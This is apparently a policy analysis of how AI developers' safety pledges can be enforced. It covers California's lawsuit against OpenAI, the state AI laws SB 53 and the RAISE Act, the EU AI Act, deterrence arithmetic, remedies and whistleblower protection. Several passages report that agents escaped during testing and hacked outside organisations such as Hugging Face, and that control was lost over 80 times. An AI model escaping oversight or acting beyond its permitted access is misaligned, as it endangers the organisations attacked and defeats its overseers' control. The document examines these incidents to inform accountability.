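| Source | Who can act | What they need to show | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Customers, staff, investors, the press | Anything people find credible, including leaks | Lost business, resignations, public pressure |
| Contract | The other party | The promise, the breach and usually a loss | Compensation, or a way out of the contract |
| Rules against misleading statements | Public prosecutors, and sometimes customers or investors | A statement, and facts that make it misleading | Penalties, repayment, court orders |
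| Agreement with a public authority | The authority that made it | A breach of the agreed terms | A court order to comply |
| Statute | The agency that the law names | A breach of a legal duty | Fines, and under some laws limits on sale |

*Reputation* works quickly and needs no court, but it can't force a developer to comply. Fortune's report on OpenAI's Superalignment team embarrassed the company but gave no one a way to obtain the missing compute. The White House accord has no penalties, so it also depends mainly on reputation.

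Contract law rarely helps with a pledge to the general public, because nobody has given the developer anything in return. A large customer or lender could write the 20% floor for safety research into its own contract, but a bank that uses the developer's chatbot loses nothing measurable when safety research gets 18.9%, so the contract would have to set a payment for the breach in advance or let the bank end the contract. A promise to donate chip-hours to a safety nonprofit is easier to enforce if it is in a contract, because the nonprofit can count the chip-hours it didn't receive.

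*Rules against misleading statements* apply more readily to false reports than to missed targets. The specimen developer admitted that it had reached only 18.9%, so its report misled nobody. If it had reported 20.4%, customers or investors who relied on that figure might have had a claim. Investors would generally also have to show that the figure was important to them.

### California's case against OpenAI

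California is now testing how far these rules reach. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. It was the first state lawsuit over these cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state claims that OpenAI actually ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and didn't comply with its own internal policies. If the court accepts this argument, a developer could face penalties for describing its safeguards misleadingly, even if no law required them. The state also calls the unsafe testing a public nuisance, a claim that doesn't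 depend on what OpenAI told anyone.

California is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

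The complaint also shows that evidence can be hard to get after the event. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A commitment can reduce such disputes by listing the records the developer must hand over, setting a deadline and treating a refusal as a breach.

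### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

When California sued OpenAI, it already had an agreement with the company. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI met certain conditions. Each state recorded its own conditions, California in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Delaware in its Statement of No Objection. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in the two documents.

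Several of these are standing commitments, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Condition | How someone could check it |
|---|---|
| When directors make safety and security decisions, they consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits | Board minutes and testimony |
| The Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release | Company rules show the power; minutes show its use |
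| The nonprofit alone appoints and removes the company's directors | Corporate records |
| Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, are not on the company's board | A comparison of the two boards |
| Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant governance changes | A comparison of notices with later changes |

The last two conditions come from the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Anyone with both lists of directors can check the condition on separate directors. Nobody can directly see whether a director who voted to release a model was thinking about the mission or about profits, although Not For Private Gain considers the condition on directors' reasons the most important of all.

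The committee's power has a similar weakness. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the committee can halt new systems it finds dangerous, but it isn't required to halt a release at a stated test score. If it approved a model that later caused harm, an attorney general would have to dispute its judgement. None of the conditions in the table sets a spending floor or a capability threshold.

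Both attorneys general rely on OpenAI's continued compliance and reserve the right to go to court, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice of changes to its mission or control, and the state can hire outside experts at OpenAI's expense, according to a summary by AI CERTs, a certification company. The notice gives the state time to object, and the experts can judge technical evidence.

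Oversight within OpenAI looks weaker. Former employee Page Hedley, who helped organise the campaign, pointed out to Obsolete that the nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors means less when the two boards are almost identical. At the time, only the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sat on just one of them. Having two such directors is an improvement, but the others still supervise themselves.

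The title page of California's November complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its nuisance law, not the 2025 agreement. If an agreement required regular reports on testing and compute, a state would have a simpler case, because it could compare the reports with the agreed terms.

### Penalties in California, New York and the EU

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
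|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Commission has enforced the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general, through the courts | Attorney general and the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
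| Does it cover a developer's own framework? | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers | The Act's duties apply; a voluntary promise is not automatically one of them |

AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists four kinds of violation that can lead to a fine: failing to publish or send a required document, making a banned misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with the developer's own framework. The last makes a voluntary promise legally enforceable, but only if the developer puts it in the framework. A developer that announces a 20% floor in a blog post but leaves it out of the framework can miss it without facing this penalty. The size of the fine depends on how serious the violation is.

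New York's law imposes a similar duty to publish and follow a framework, according to Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that amendments in March 2026 cut the planned fines by 90%. Before that, a developer could have faced up to $10 million for its first violation and $30 million for each later one. The amended law also lets the Department of Financial Services write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Those rules could eventually matter more than the fines if they specify what a framework must contain.

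The EU has stronger powers. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some concerned safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that false or incomplete answers can lead to fines, and that the office may test a model itself if the information isn't sufficient.

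By October the EU was also looking into incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. If it doesn't, the EU's largest fines may not apply to some of the most dangerous internal uses.

Enforcement can also draw political opposition. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies when it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Researchers and campaigners still urged the Commission to use its AI penalties, because the first few months would probably set expectations for years. The American fuel-economy rules are an example of the alternative, since they remain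 in force but the maximum fine for breaking them is zero.

### When a fine deters

One percentage point of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 is about $90 million. Suppose a developer with the same bill can save that much by missing its safety floor by one point. If it cares only about money, a fine deters it when:

chance of detection × penalty > saving

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to outweigh $90 million |
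|---|---|
| 100% | $90 million |
| 50% | $180 million |
| 10% | $900 million |

A single $1 million fine wouldn't deter this breach even if detection were certain, because the developer would still be $89 million better off. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million, which is enough to deter the breach if the chance of detection is above 15%. But the EU AI Act doesn't set a safety spending floor, so the Commission couldn't impose that fine just because a developer had fallen below its own.

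The result also depends on how a court counts violations. SB 53 doesn't specify whether missing a floor for six months is one violation or one for each day. If each day counts, at $1 million a day, the maximum for the first half of 2026 would be $181 million, enough to deter the developer if it had slightly more than an even chance of being caught. Under the $2,500 penalty that California seeks from OpenAI, it would take 36,000 violations by one defendant to reach $90 million. A court could easily reach that number by counting every customer who saw a misleading announcement, but is unlikely to reach it by counting only the announcements. A commitment should therefore define the unit of breach, for example each percentage point missed in each quarter.

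*Reputation* could change the calculation. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 0.01% fall in value is a loss of $100 million, which is more than the saving. But investors may not mind a missed safety floor, and some might welcome the lower costs.

*Repeated violations* increase both what a developer gains and what it risks. A developer that misses the floor by one point in six consecutive half-years saves $540 million if its bill stays the same. If each half-year counts as one violation, New York's maximum fines add up to $16 million. But getting caught once could lead an auditor to check the earlier logs and expose all six breaches at once.

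The saving may also be the wrong basis for setting a fine. A developer racing to release a model first may value compute at more than its price. And a developer that skips a biology test may save almost nothing but put many people at risk, so a fine equal to the saving would be far too small. However, many managers would keep a promise without the threat of a fine, especially if they had to sign the report themselves.

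### Remedies when the model may already be gone

A developer that replaces its models every few weeks may have retired the offending one before anyone proves a breach. The remedy then has to apply to the developer, its records or its next model.

| Remedy | Most useful for | If the model has been retired |
|---|---|---|
| Making up the shortfall | Spending floors | Works unchanged, since the developer still owes the chip-hours |
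| Cure period | Late reports and missing tests | The developer tests a stored copy and corrects the record |
| Rising penalties | Repeated breaches | The count stays with the developer and doesn't restart with a new model |
| Automatic limit on training or release | Capability thresholds and serious testing failures | The limit applies to the successor |
| Withdrawal | Systems that are dangerous now | No effect on the old model, but it can cover surviving copies and models trained on its outputs |

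*Making up a shortfall* works best for spending commitments. The developer in the example used 800 million chip-hours and fell 8.8 million short of its floor for safety research. If it uses 900 million the next quarter under the same terms, it owes the 180 million required for that quarter plus the missing 8.8 million, or about 21% of the chip-hours it uses. This repairs some of the damage, but safety research done after a model's release can't inform the decision to release it.

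Requiring a developer to make up only the missing hours is a weak deterrent, because a developer that escapes detection keeps them all. If the chance of getting caught is 50%, the developer must owe more than twice the shortfall for cheating to make it lose hours on average. At exactly twice the shortfall, the example developer would owe 197.6 million chip-hours, or about 22%.

A *cure period* gives the developer a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, to correct a breach before it faces a penalty. This is reasonable for a late report but dangerous for a model that has passed a capability ceiling, unless the developer stops the use in question while it investigates. Developers should securely store the weights, instructions and filters of retired systems for a few years, because nobody can run a missing test later without them.

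*Rising penalties* need to increase steeply. If a $1 million fine doubled with each breach, it would not exceed the $90 million saving until the eighth breach, after four years of missed half-yearly floors. A fine based on the amount saved would reach that level sooner.

An *automatic limit* could bar a developer from starting a new frontier training run or releasing a new model until it has shown that it complies again. This would penalize slow compliance without requiring a long court case first. A limit meant to reduce danger would have to cover more than pretraining. Anthropic recently delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, but *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days if other research continues.

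*Withdrawal* acts directly on the danger. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam argues in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a one-time penalty. He expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the EU's first year of enforcement. But withdrawal also disrupts customers who did nothing wrong, and it can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. It would usually be out of proportion to a missed minimum-spending commitment.

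### False alarms, disputes and appeals

Severe automatic remedies are risky if the measurements are often wrong. Suppose auditors make 1,000 quarterly checks, and 50 of them involve a real breach. If the auditors detect 90% of the breaches but raise a false alarm in 5% of the other cases, they would report 45 real breaches and about 48 false ones, so slightly more than half of the alarms would be false.

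A second, independent check with the same error rates would confirm about 41 of the real breaches and only two of the false alarms, but it would miss four or five real breaches that the first check caught. An alarm should therefore lead at once to minor, reversible steps, such as preserving records and pausing a disputed internal use, while fines and long bans should wait for the second check.

An appeal needs a deadline and a rule for what happens in the meantime. If the appeal concerns a spending floor, the developer can carry on while another auditor recounts the hours, because it can make up a shortfall later. If it concerns a model that may have passed a dangerous threshold, the restriction should remain during the appeal. A second team should test the stored version under the original conditions, since a newer version could pass even if the old one would fail.

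Someone must also make the final decision to block a model. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which became public in the autumn, would have had the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, using an independent evaluator's assessment as support. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a statement in which the company's head of federal affairs described this aim. Court review protects a developer against an arbitrary decision, but the model could do harm while the judge hears the case. An agency could impose a short block itself and need court approval for a longer one.

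### Protecting people who report a breach

Better detection reduces the fine needed for deterrence. If whistleblowers raise the chance of catching the $90 million breach from 10% to 50%, the necessary fine falls from $900 million to $180 million. AI Futures Project suggests that, with sufficiently harsh penalties, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company allocates its compute.

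SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against "covered" employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused.

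If a case reaches court, the employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. This helps employees because the company usually holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

The protection has gaps for standing commitments. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on the chips may be the first to notice false labels in the log but fall outside that group. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but missing the spending floor may not be a violation if the floor isn't in the company's framework. SB 53 also doesn't protect reports to journalists or nonprofit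 evaluators.

The EU's AI Office has a secure inbox where people with inside knowledge can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security. The Office's ordinary complaints tool requires a name and does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. Companies that build on another developer's model have a separate channel for complaints about those duties. A developer making a voluntary promise could copy the anonymous inbox but have an outside auditor run it.

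### Binding one company but not its rivals

A company that keeps a demanding promise may lose ground to rivals that made none. Anthropic gave this reason for weakening its promise to pause. Enforcement can make the problem worse because it penalises a company that promised 20% and delivered 18.9%, but not one that promised nothing and delivered 2%.

A law that sets the same minimum requirements for every large developer avoids this, but it invites the opposite suspicion. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Amodei's call for mandatory embedded evaluators would raise rivals' costs, because a limit that Anthropic imposes on itself becomes an advantage once the state extends it to everyone else. This is a reason to examine who benefits from the details of a rule, especially if it includes requirements that only the richest laboratories can afford.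 But a company can gain from a rule that also protects the public, so the argument doesn't show that the rule is unnecessary.

Companies could instead make conditional promises. A developer might promise 20% for as long as its two largest rivals each report at least 15%. It would then need verified figures from both, and either rival could release it from the promise by reporting less than 15%. A joint promise also raises antitrust risks, which *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) discusses. It would be safer for the developer to promise an unconditional minimum that it can sustain alone, and a higher level that takes effect when a law binds its rivals.

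Officials can enforce a rule unevenly, even if it applies to every developer, by choosing whom to pursue. They have less room to do so when the rule is based on a percentage of compute than when it depends on a judgement of risk.

### Amodei's principles and the AI Futures Project's reply

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an outline for federal legislation that would turn several of Anthropic's voluntary practices into duties for every frontier developer. It has five principles:

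1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models.
3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the access of an employee.
4. Companies wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models' capabilities.
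5. Companies meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The government could block a release, or internal training or use, if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secret ones. According to passages in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, Amodei would leave states largely free to pass stronger laws, and opposes letting companies escape liability for harm just because they complied with the legislation. A developer could therefore meet every reporting duty and still owe compensation if it had been careless.

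Lifland's reply, a day later, supports the first three principles and the power to block. He thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. He also likes the waiting period but wants it to be longer. In his group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's current 14-day wait, if it applied throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the figures for 60 to 90 days assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

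The main disagreement is over the fifth principle. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research than block models that pass capability thresholds without matching safety improvements. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his colleagues Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield warn that nobody can reliably assess a model's future dangers, so case-by-case decisions might let companies continue dangerous work with official approval. A cap is also easier to enforce, because a regulator can prove a breach from a job log, whereas a company accused of passing a threshold can contest the test, the safeguards and the size of the risk.

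Lifland also thinks domestic rules can't make the risk very small, because that would take many years of slowdown and the American lead over China is much shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement, whereas Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of the principles but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He told readers to judge the company by its actions and pointed out that the only federal bill it had supported would have overridden some state laws and narrowed the government's power to block models. Because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, a weak federal act could remove California's penalties for breaking a published framework without replacing them with stronger ones.
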